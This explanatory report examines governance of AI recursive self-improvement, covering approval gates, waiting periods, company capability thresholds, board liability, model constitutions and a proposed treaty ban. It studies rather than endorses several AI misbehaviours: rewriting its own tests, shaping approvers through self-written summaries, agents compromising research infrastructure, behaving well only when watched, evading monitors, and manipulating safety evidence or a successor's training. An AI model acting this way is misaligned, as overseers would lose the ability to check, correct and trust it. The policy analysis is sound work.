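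People are much harder to replace when the gate itself needs changing. Tests go out of date as systems improve. If the AI system writes and installs the new tests, it can change the gate that is supposed to check it. A second AI system could control the tests, but then something has to control the second system. The chain ends either in a rule that nobody can update or in people. This supports a narrower claim than Zhang and colleagues make. People need to control the tests, the permissions and the signing keys, but an automatic gate could handle routine edits.

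If the person approving a change relies on a summary written by the AI system, the system can influence the decision without altering the approval controls. Approvers therefore need evidence from other sources, such as logs the system can't edit and tests that another team ran. Developers can also be wrong about what a system is able to change, as OpenAI was when its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026.

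### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combines approval and delay in an outline for American legislation. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, an article in India's Business Standard, describes his five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
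- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or training if they judged the risk unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give outside reviewers the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic.
- **Speed limits on self-improvement.** The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to any new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities".
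- **Pacing the frontier.** Developers could not train or deploy models beyond specified capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

Testing and auditing is the principle that gives someone the authority to refuse approval. A waiting period expires, so if officials do nothing for 90 days, the new model starts work on its successor. Under the Beijing rule, the model could not start that work until someone approved it. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait. However, an understaffed agency might not finish its tests in time to know that it should.

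Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. In his September essay, which The Indian Express quotes, he argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used the time to advance alignment. He also wanted more time for testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

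Extra time may be most valuable when AI progress is fastest. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* warns that a burst of progress might come just as extremely dangerous capabilities emerge and previously effective alignment techniques fail. A developer in that position couldn't assume its earlier safety tests were still adequate, and it would need time to design new ones.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter. Mathur describes it as an experiment that the company may extend. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Amodei argues that even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting on the next one. But two weeks is little time to design, run and interpret tests of unfamiliar behaviour. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, a one-year delay would take about four waits of 90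 days, or 26 waits of 14 days.

Once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use, the exemption for safety work lets safety researchers use the best available model before capabilities researchers can, which should help safety research catch up. The exemption is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. Anthropic is improving its training data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, to make its models better aligned. Cleaner data and better tasks could easily make the next model more capable too. An embedded evaluator could check how a company classifies such projects, but some will be both safety and capabilities work.

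A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors. Amodei says leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a lead. He concludes that voluntary commitments aren't enough, since one company that ignored the standards could endanger everyone. A law would apply the delay to all American developers, and he wants it to set minimum requirements that individual states could add to. It would also impose on Anthropic's rivals a burden that Anthropic has already started to bear, which gives the company a commercial interest in the proposal. Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind, would not have to wait.

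Some critics want much more than a delay. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### How much a waiting period slows the loop

A fixed delay appeals to people who worry about runaway progress because it limits how many generations of models a developer can build in a year. If each generation takes T days to build and the developer then waits W days before starting the next, there can be at most 365/(T + W) generations a year. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and aren't forecasts.

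| Days to build a generation (T) | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Close to zero | No limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 90-day wait slows a fast self-improvement loop much more than a slow one. When a generation takes 120 days to build, the wait cuts the number of generations per year by 43 per cent. When it takes 30 days, the wait cuts the number by 75 per cent. However short the building time becomes, there can be only about four generations a year. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. The time it takes to retrain a model from scratch already slows the loop in a similar way. A legal wait would preserve some of that delay if AI systems learned to retrain much faster.

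At today's building time of 120 days, the 14-day wait lowers the number of generations by only about a tenth. It would not become a serious constraint unless building times fell to a few weeks, and even then it would allow many more generations than a 90-day wait.

The calculation assumes that all work on the next generation stops during the wait, but people and older models keep working on it. Suppose a new model could build its successor in 30 days, while an older model that has already completed its waiting period would need 60. With a 90-day wait, the formula gives 120 days until the successor is built, but the older model could build it in 60 without the new one.

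The rule would still have achieved something in that case, because the new model would have had no influence on capabilities research for 90 days. A 90-day wait limits how quickly improvements can build on each other. If each model helps to build the next, the wait allows about four generations a year, although a developer can produce other models in parallel. The wait does not limit how much each generation improves, so four generations that each doubled some ability would still multiply it by 16 in a year.

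Someone also has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. If the threshold were a 10 per cent gain on some agreed measure, a developer could release successive models that each improved by 4 per cent. None would trigger a wait, but after three the total gain would exceed 12 per cent. Lawmakers could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, not with its immediate predecessor. They would still have to choose the measure, and a developer that knew it in advance could train a more capable model that still scored below the threshold.

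The waiting period raises similar problems. It starts when training ends, but a developer can use a partly trained version before then. A self-modifying agent might also become much better at research by rewriting its tools and memory while the underlying model stays the same, so a rule about newly trained models wouldn't apply. Requiring approval for changes to the code suits such agents better than a waiting period.

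### Who answers for an approval

Approval means little if everyone involved can later blame someone else. An article in the National Law Review proposes borrowing from financial regulation, which makes broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities, responsible for supervising their automated systems and requires them to name the individual supervisors. If a trading algorithm malfunctions, the firm can't avoid liability by blaming the software.

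A company with a highly autonomous AI system could name a senior person who is accountable for its behavior. That person would need the authority to pause or restrict the system, and enough understanding of it to know when to do so. Written procedures would set out how the company monitors the system, when it refers a case to a human reviewer and who that reviewer is. Before a model could modify itself or build its successor, a person would have to approve the step and the company would have to document the approval.

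These duties would grow with the system's independence. Existing frameworks, by contrast, tend to classify AI by its purpose, such as hiring or lending, according to the National Law Review article. A drafting assistant would need little more than ordinary supervision, while a model that could change its own code would need close supervision whatever its business purpose. This approach would cover the automated research that Article 14 leaves out.

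Anthropic already has a named approver of sorts, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who signs off risk assessments before more powerful training runs, according to Freedom Bunker. Financial regulators can punish a supervisor who fails to supervise, but an officer whose role rests only on company policy answers mainly to the company. Naming an approver also doesn't give that person the time or expertise to understand what they sign, and without those they would mostly serve as someone to blame.

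Company law may already make boards partly responsible for self-improving AI. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards whose companies deploy it are exposed to liability under the law of Delaware, where almost all the leading American developers are incorporated. Under the paper's definition, a system is recursively self-improving only if it makes lasting changes to the mechanisms that improve it, gets better at doing so over time, and faces few human checks.

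Delaware's duty of oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, which held that directors can be liable for failing to build a system that brings serious risks to their attention. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors can be liable if they made no real attempt to create a reporting system, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Both require bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, the state's supreme court stressed that a board needs a way to learn about risks critical to the company's business. A 2023 decision involving McDonald's extended the duty to officers within their own areas, so it could apply to a technology chief who designed a self-improving system.

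The Stanford Law School post identifies three controls that a board could require its managers to report on. An approval gate stops unauthorised changes, a sandbox limits what a change can affect, and tamper-proof logs record what happened. Leaving out the gate and switching off the logs to save money would be a deliberate choice. If directors approved it after a written warning that the system would become impossible to monitor, shareholders would have a plausible case for bad faith. The directors' duty could extend well beyond AI developers, for example to a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight.

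No court has yet applied the doctrine to self-improving AI, and such a claim would face considerable obstacles. Delaware's courts dismissed a similar claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose compromised updates let attackers into thousands of customers' networks, because the shareholders hadn't shown specific facts pointing to bad faith. Courts are also reluctant to punish directors for misjudging ordinary business risks. The post therefore advises company lawyers to present control of self-improving AI to the board as a safety and compliance duty. This is easier to do at developers covered by California's SB 53, which already have to report on risks from internal use of their models.

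Even a successful lawsuit would be a weak substitute for an approval rule. It would come after the damage, and any compensation would normally go to the company rather than the people its system harmed, because shareholders bring such claims on the company's behalf. The bad-faith requirement can also discourage directors from asking awkward questions, because a written warning they ignored is the best evidence against them. Directors must set up a reporting system, which limits how far they can protect themselves by staying ignorant, but courts largely let the board design it.

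## The case for principles and thresholds set in advance

Shareholders can sue only after something has gone wrong. Supporters of advance principles want developers to commit earlier, before they have a finished model that could earn money or build its successor. "Principle-based governance" can mean general principles for all developers, capability thresholds that a company sets for itself, or principles that a company trains its model to follow. These need to be treated separately because a breach looks different in each case, and different people can notice it.

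### General principles for developers

In January 2017, AI researchers at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles. One of these principles requires developers to apply strict safety and control measures to any system designed to improve itself recursively or copy itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or numbers.

The best argument for such principles is that they outlast particular techniques. The Asilomar meeting took place months before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A rule written then about specific algorithms would be obsolete now, but the principle still addresses the right concern. It also covers copying, which became a practical concern once companies could run thousands of agents at a time.

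The drawback is that the wording is vague. People could reasonably disagree about whether A-Evolve-Training, which ran for weeks without intervention, was under strict control. The word "designed" also leaves a loophole, because a frontier developer can say that it designed its model to write code for customers and that using it to develop the next model is incidental.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Under these principles, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and those who build and run AI systems should be accountable for them. The principles don't mention recursive self-improvement. Non-binding principles like these can also shape later law. The European Union's AI Act uses a definition of an AI system that closely follows the OECD's and allows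 for systems that adapt after deployment, so a self-modifying agent doesn't fall outside the Act merely because it changes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers more practical guidance in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to Stanford Law School, these call for inventories of models, records of where models and data came from, control over changes, monitoring, and plans for responding to incidents. A company whose customer-service agent rewrites its own prompts would need to record each new version and be able to restore an old one.

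Even voluntary guidance can acquire some legal force. Stanford Law School expects courts to treat NIST's framework as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable. A company wouldn't lose a case just because it skipped one control, but without a record of how its agent had changed, its directors would find it harder to show they had any reasonable system of oversight.

OpenAI says that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI) is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It would make the decision depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". To support this, it wants international technical standards that include common measures of progress towards RSI, human-oversight rules that trigger an immediate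 review, and procedures for classifying and reporting incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). National governments would choose whether to write any of this into law. OpenAI says it is not proposing licences or mandatory approval before release, which leaves open who would decide that full RSI had become safe.

Companies may also adopt good practices without a law, to compete for staff. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's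 RSP v3.0*. That fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish them.

A breach of a general principle is hard to establish. Anyone can accuse a company of violating the Asilomar principle, but nobody has the job of deciding whether the accusation is true. A breach of NIST's guidance is easier to identify because NIST asks companies to keep records, and an auditor or a court with access to the company can check whether they exist.

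### What a threshold adds

A capability threshold specifies in advance what level of AI capability will trigger action. A company that says "we will be careful when AI accelerates our research" can always claim that this hasn't happened yet. If it has defined how much acceleration counts, outsiders can argue about whether the threshold has been met, and the company has a reason to prepare.

Preparation may be the most underrated benefit of setting goals in advance. Anthropic publishes goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls a "forcing function" for work that commercial priorities would otherwise crowd out. One goal was to build an internal system by 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The system had to be at least as good as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap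 Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties the company had run since April. Anthropic graded its own work, but the goal had a deadline and a benchmark, so a failure would have been hard to disguise.

A threshold is harder to apply to AI research than to cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes its Critical level for cyber capabilities as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can give a model that task and see whether it succeeds. But to measure how much AI has accelerated research, a company has to estimate how fast the research would have progressed without AI, which it can't observe.

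### How three companies define the level

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so each row gives the date of its wording. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

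| Framework | Level at which AI speeds up AI research | What the company promises there | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and an independent trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous |
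| OpenAI, April 2025 | **High:** as if every OpenAI researcher had gained a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | **High:** stronger security. **Critical:** no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision |
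| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | **Acceleration:** AI use has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. **Automation:** AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Tighter security for model weights, and a reviewed safety case before external release or large-scale internal use | Google's internal governance bodies |

Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but set no threshold for automated AI research. xAI's 2025 framework didn't set one either, although it covered loss of control, which xAI measured partly by how often a model lies.

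A company could cross Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's. Suppose a generation of progress took 20 weeks in 2024. At twice that rate, it would take 10 weeks, which could meet Anthropic's threshold if automation was plausibly responsible and further acceleration looked likely. OpenAI's Critical level would require the same progress in four weeks.

OpenAI promises the strictest response in the table, a halt, at its Critical level, but its models would have to be much more capable to reach that level. Anthropic's threshold comes sooner and leads mostly to more security, monitoring and disclosure. There is a case for both choices. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to better logging, while an early trigger for a halt would tempt a company to explain the evidence away.

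All three companies also decide for themselves whether they have reached the level. Google DeepMind has the most room for judgement because its phrase "substantially accelerating" includes no figure.

### What Anthropic promises and what it only recommends

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are much more demanding. Under these recommendations, a developer at the automated-research threshold should make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, including hackers backed by powerful states and malicious insiders as senior as the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then AI systems may be doing much of the safety analysis, so Anthropic says reviewers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

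The company does not promise to meet this standard on its own. An earlier version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company now argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

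Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will match their safety measures and delay until it has done so. Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

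A defender of this approach would point out that a conditional promise is easier to keep. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. The conditions also show other companies what they would get in return for better safety measures, which could help them reach an agreement.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

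Anthropic has repeatedly redefined the level at which AI research becomes dangerous. In March 2025 it set two thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically faster progress. By February 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level threshold. But this was becoming increasingly difficult to establish, and the assessments were more subjective than the company wanted.

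Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. The new threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

Doubling the pace of AI progress may take much more than making every researcher twice as productive. Gains in AI multiply, so doubling the pace means squaring a year's gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. To double the pace, a developer would have to achieve two such years' gain, 9 × 9 = 81, in one year. If progress grew with the square root of research effort, for example, doubling the pace would take four times the effort.

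On 8 July 2026 Anthropic revised the wording again to settle a case from internal discussion. AI might be making progress much faster than people could alone, while the overall pace was flat or falling because the remaining problems were harder. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. To meet it, progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

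Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed was 10 points a year on some index, and people working alone would now manage only 5. If AI help keeps the pace at 10, AI has doubled the pace people would manage alone, but the company would still need to reach 20 points a year to meet the threshold.

This makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect an intelligence explosion, as Anthropic says it is, because a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect a runaway one. But in this example AI is responsible for half of all progress, and staff may already depend on it for work they can't easily check. Anthropic covers part of that danger with a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It applies, at any pace of progress, to systems that could plausibly manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence of their safety.

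The revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next risk report. That report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that changes a threshold just before reporting against it invites suspicion, even when the change is reasonable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions went from simple statements to more specific ones. More detail makes disputes easier to settle, but it also gives a company more grounds for saying that the threshold hasn't been met.

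The current wording also lets Anthropic act on a forecast, because it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time benchmark results show that progress has accelerated, the research behind them is already finished, so a company that waited for them would adopt its safeguards at least one model too late. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models.

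### Who could notice a broken promise

A developer that crosses a threshold breaches its policy only if it then doesn't do what the policy promises, or denies having crossed it. Outsiders can easily see that a risk report is late, but they need internal data to judge whether progress has doubled, and why.

Employees are best placed to raise the alarm. At least 200 of Anthropic's staff receive each risk report in full, and they can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. An outside firm also checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its judgements about risk were right. Breaches can be undramatic. In the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, so those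 tests might have understated what its models could do. Outsiders would have been unlikely to discover that techniques were missing.

An outside reviewer with enough access can challenge the company's main conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers models past the threshold and has significant redactions, although the independent trust can ask for one at any time.

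A company can also change its policy, and no reviewer would count that as a breach. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's February rewrite, notes that the company always had the right to make such changes. The company's board must approve each change, and the company publishes the new text with a list of changes, but the public can't prevent them.

Operational promises are much easier to test. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train models in environments without internet access and that it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. An embedded evaluator could time a stop and check whether OpenAI met its own standard. The test would not show whether anyone would give the order in time.

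### Principles trained into the model

General principles and thresholds bind companies, while a model constitution, or behaviour specification, describes how the model should act. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its the Model Spec.

Anthropic researchers described the original training method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In simplified form it works like this:

1. The developer writes a set of principles, such as "don't deceive the people you work for".
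2. The model answers a difficult request. It then criticises its own answer in light of one of the principles and writes a better one. The developer trains the model on the improved answers.
3. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, which learns to score answers.
4. The developer trains the first model by reinforcement learning, adjusting its weights so that it produces answers with higher scores.

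A research agent might, for example, have to report on a training run in which one safety test failed, and leave the failure out of its first draft. In step 2 it would notice the omission and rewrite the report. After training on many thousands of such examples, the model should mention failed tests without a reminder. The principles have by then influenced its weights, so it no longer needs the document in its context.

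OpenAI has described a related method called deliberative alignment. A model first answers requests that include the relevant rules, and another model keeps only the answers that follow them. OpenAI then trains the model on those answers with the rules removed from the requests, so it learns to recall and reason about the rules before it acts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI has also added controls during reinforcement learning to discourage deception, attempts to bypass safeguards, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

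Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to accept oversight. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human control during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it must not lie to its overseers, secretly do poor work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. OpenAI's Model Spec bars the model from pursuing goals of its own, such as preserving itself or gaining resources.

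Anthropic's constitution also requires that when Claude helps develop another model, it should shape that model only as Claude's instructions and the intentions behind them require. Claude shouldn't push its own views about what the training should achieve or try to preserve its own traits in a successor. It should evaluate its copies and successors without special leniency, and keep both its work and the models it helps build understandable to people.

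The case for training models on principles gets stronger as people review less of the models' work. Suppose that AI agents make 10,000 changes a day to a developer's research code and staff can read 500. The other 95% go through unread. Rules about approval do little for those changes, but a model that reliably reports its own mistakes will report them even when no one is checking. Advocates also hope that a model trained on principles and the reasons for them will behave well in situations that no one thought to test.

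A published constitution also helps outsiders tell mistakes from intended behaviour. If a model hides information to protect its developer's reputation, outsiders can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the company wanted that. If the constitution forbids this, the behaviour is a fault that the company has to explain. Publication also makes it riskier for an executive to give a model secret loyalties, because training it to favour one person would contradict the public text.

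A grader that shares the model's blind spots may reward answers that only sound honest, creating the self-confirming loop that Chen and colleagues describe. A model could also learn to follow the principles only when someone seems likely to be checking. And because the result is stored in the model's weights, it doesn't protect against later training that changes them. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in safety rules that a program can edit.

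Anthropic doesn't treat a constitution as a substitute for oversight. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company does not currently expect that Claude could safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and it is considering changes to its scaling policy to preserve human control. The more modest case for a constitution is that it fails in different circumstances from outside controls, so a well-trained model may behave properly when a monitor is broken, and a monitor may catch a badly trained model. The two protections are less independent if the model is capable enough to recognise and avoid the monitor.

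Either the model or the developer can breach a constitution. A research agent that adjusted its successor's training data to preserve its own style would violate Anthropic's constitution, even if the company had trained it in good faith. The developer would be at fault if it trained the model towards something the public constitution ruled out. Anyone with access to a released model can test for breaches by the model by giving it thousands of tasks and comparing its behaviour with the constitution. If a model is used only inside the company, staff, embedded evaluators or automated monitors have to check its behaviour.

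The second kind usually leaves evidence in training data and internal records. For its automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans, among other measures, to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for training that conflicts with the constitution and for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. If Claude does the searching, Anthropic will be relying on a model trained on the constitution to report violations of it.

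## The case for a ban and the case against special rules

Disclosure laws, waiting periods and model constitutions all let AI systems keep building their successors, provided that the developer reports the work, delays it or trains the model well enough. Some critics of these measures want governments to ban full recursive self-improvement (RSI) because they doubt that anyone could control it. Others regard using AI to improve AI as ordinary engineering and expect special rules for it to do more harm than good.

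### Aguirre's argument for stopping

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times that research accelerates as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people do. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he warns that if AI systems autonomously improve themselves or build their successors, people will lose the ability to "monitor, understand or control them".

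If he is right, the milder safeguards would fail together. An auditor can't interpret the records of research that no person understands, and an approver can't judge it. A model constitution would last only as long as each model passed it on faithfully to the next.

Aguirre (2023) would close the "gates" to systems that are at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. Developers could still work on a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any chemist, because it is neither autonomous nor general. Aguirre also wants Anthropic to stop pursuing RSI immediately and to campaign for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about RSI while telling investors that it is a competitive advantage. OpenAI is open to similar criticism, since it has set a date for an automated AI researcher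 while admitting that it doesn't know how to reach full RSI safely.

Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, takes a less absolute position in *We must pressure AI companies*. He wants countries to make companies limit RSI until researchers have worked out how to make it safe, and he opposes any law that would shield the companies from liability.

Aguirre attributes his prediction to "most experts", which goes beyond the evidence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, support a ban but acknowledge that experts differ. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But the argument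 for a ban doesn't need a consensus, since, as Scher and colleagues point out, the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10 per cent.

### A treaty to halt progress

The paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes the full text of a possible treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until the danger had passed, which could take decades.

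Training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the approval threshold and about four years to reach the ban threshold.

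Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At that rate, a developer could match it in about 15 months with a training run within the treaty's limits. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, although its drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

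The treaty's drafters want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In the year since the drafters wrote this, developers have handed much of their research work to AI, so a treaty signed now would probably need these more invasive controls from the start.

If a country broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means. MIRI's team concedes that the plan would sacrifice some benefits of AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the current race creates a greater risk of such abuse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also admit that there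 is no political will for the treaty. Their staged version starts with transparency and confidence-building, which many opponents of a ban would accept.

### What inspectors would have to verify

Neither the United States nor China would stop frontier AI research just because the other promised to. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help countries trust each other's compliance. The table groups some of them by what inspectors would check.

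| Target | Possible checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track new chips from the factory; find existing ones through supply records, power use and inspections | Secret data centres |
| Training runs | Review code and data for new methods | Covers only the chips that inspectors know about |
| Internal use of AI | Scan prompts and outputs for prohibited research; review code automatically; place auditors in companies | Users or models may disguise the work |
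| Researchers | Interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work | Automated projects need few people |

Research is harder to detect than training. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. A cluster of that size would be legal and unmonitored under MIRI's own treaty. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so someone breaking the treaty would eventually want a big cluster to test them. Inspectors who reviewed the code for every large training run might spot a method developed in secret.

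Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. For now, most covert projects would need chips and skilled researchers, who might reveal the project, but one that used capable AI systems instead of researchers would need only the chips. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If AI made the remaining researchers 20 times as productive, 5 per cent of the effort would be enough to restore the original pace. He is unsure how easily countries could verify a halt, and warns that a careless government could use some of these tools for surveillance or political repression.

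### The employees' letter and Anthropic's offer

Many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down. According to the programmer Simon Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement that warned of AI outrunning human control. The signatories told the US government that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked it to support an international effort to build those tools.

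The letter's signatories did not ask for a ban or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for future coordination without changing the pace now. Amodei, who opposes a pause, signed it. So although the letter is good evidence that people close to the research are worried about its speed, it is weak evidence that they support MIRI's treaty.

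Governments matter here because no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. Verification could change that, because each company could slow down knowing it would find out if the others hadn't. Detection would have to be quick. If a company that cheated could make progress at twice the normal rate, six months of undetected work would give it a year's worth of progress over competitors that had stopped.

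In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and notes that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

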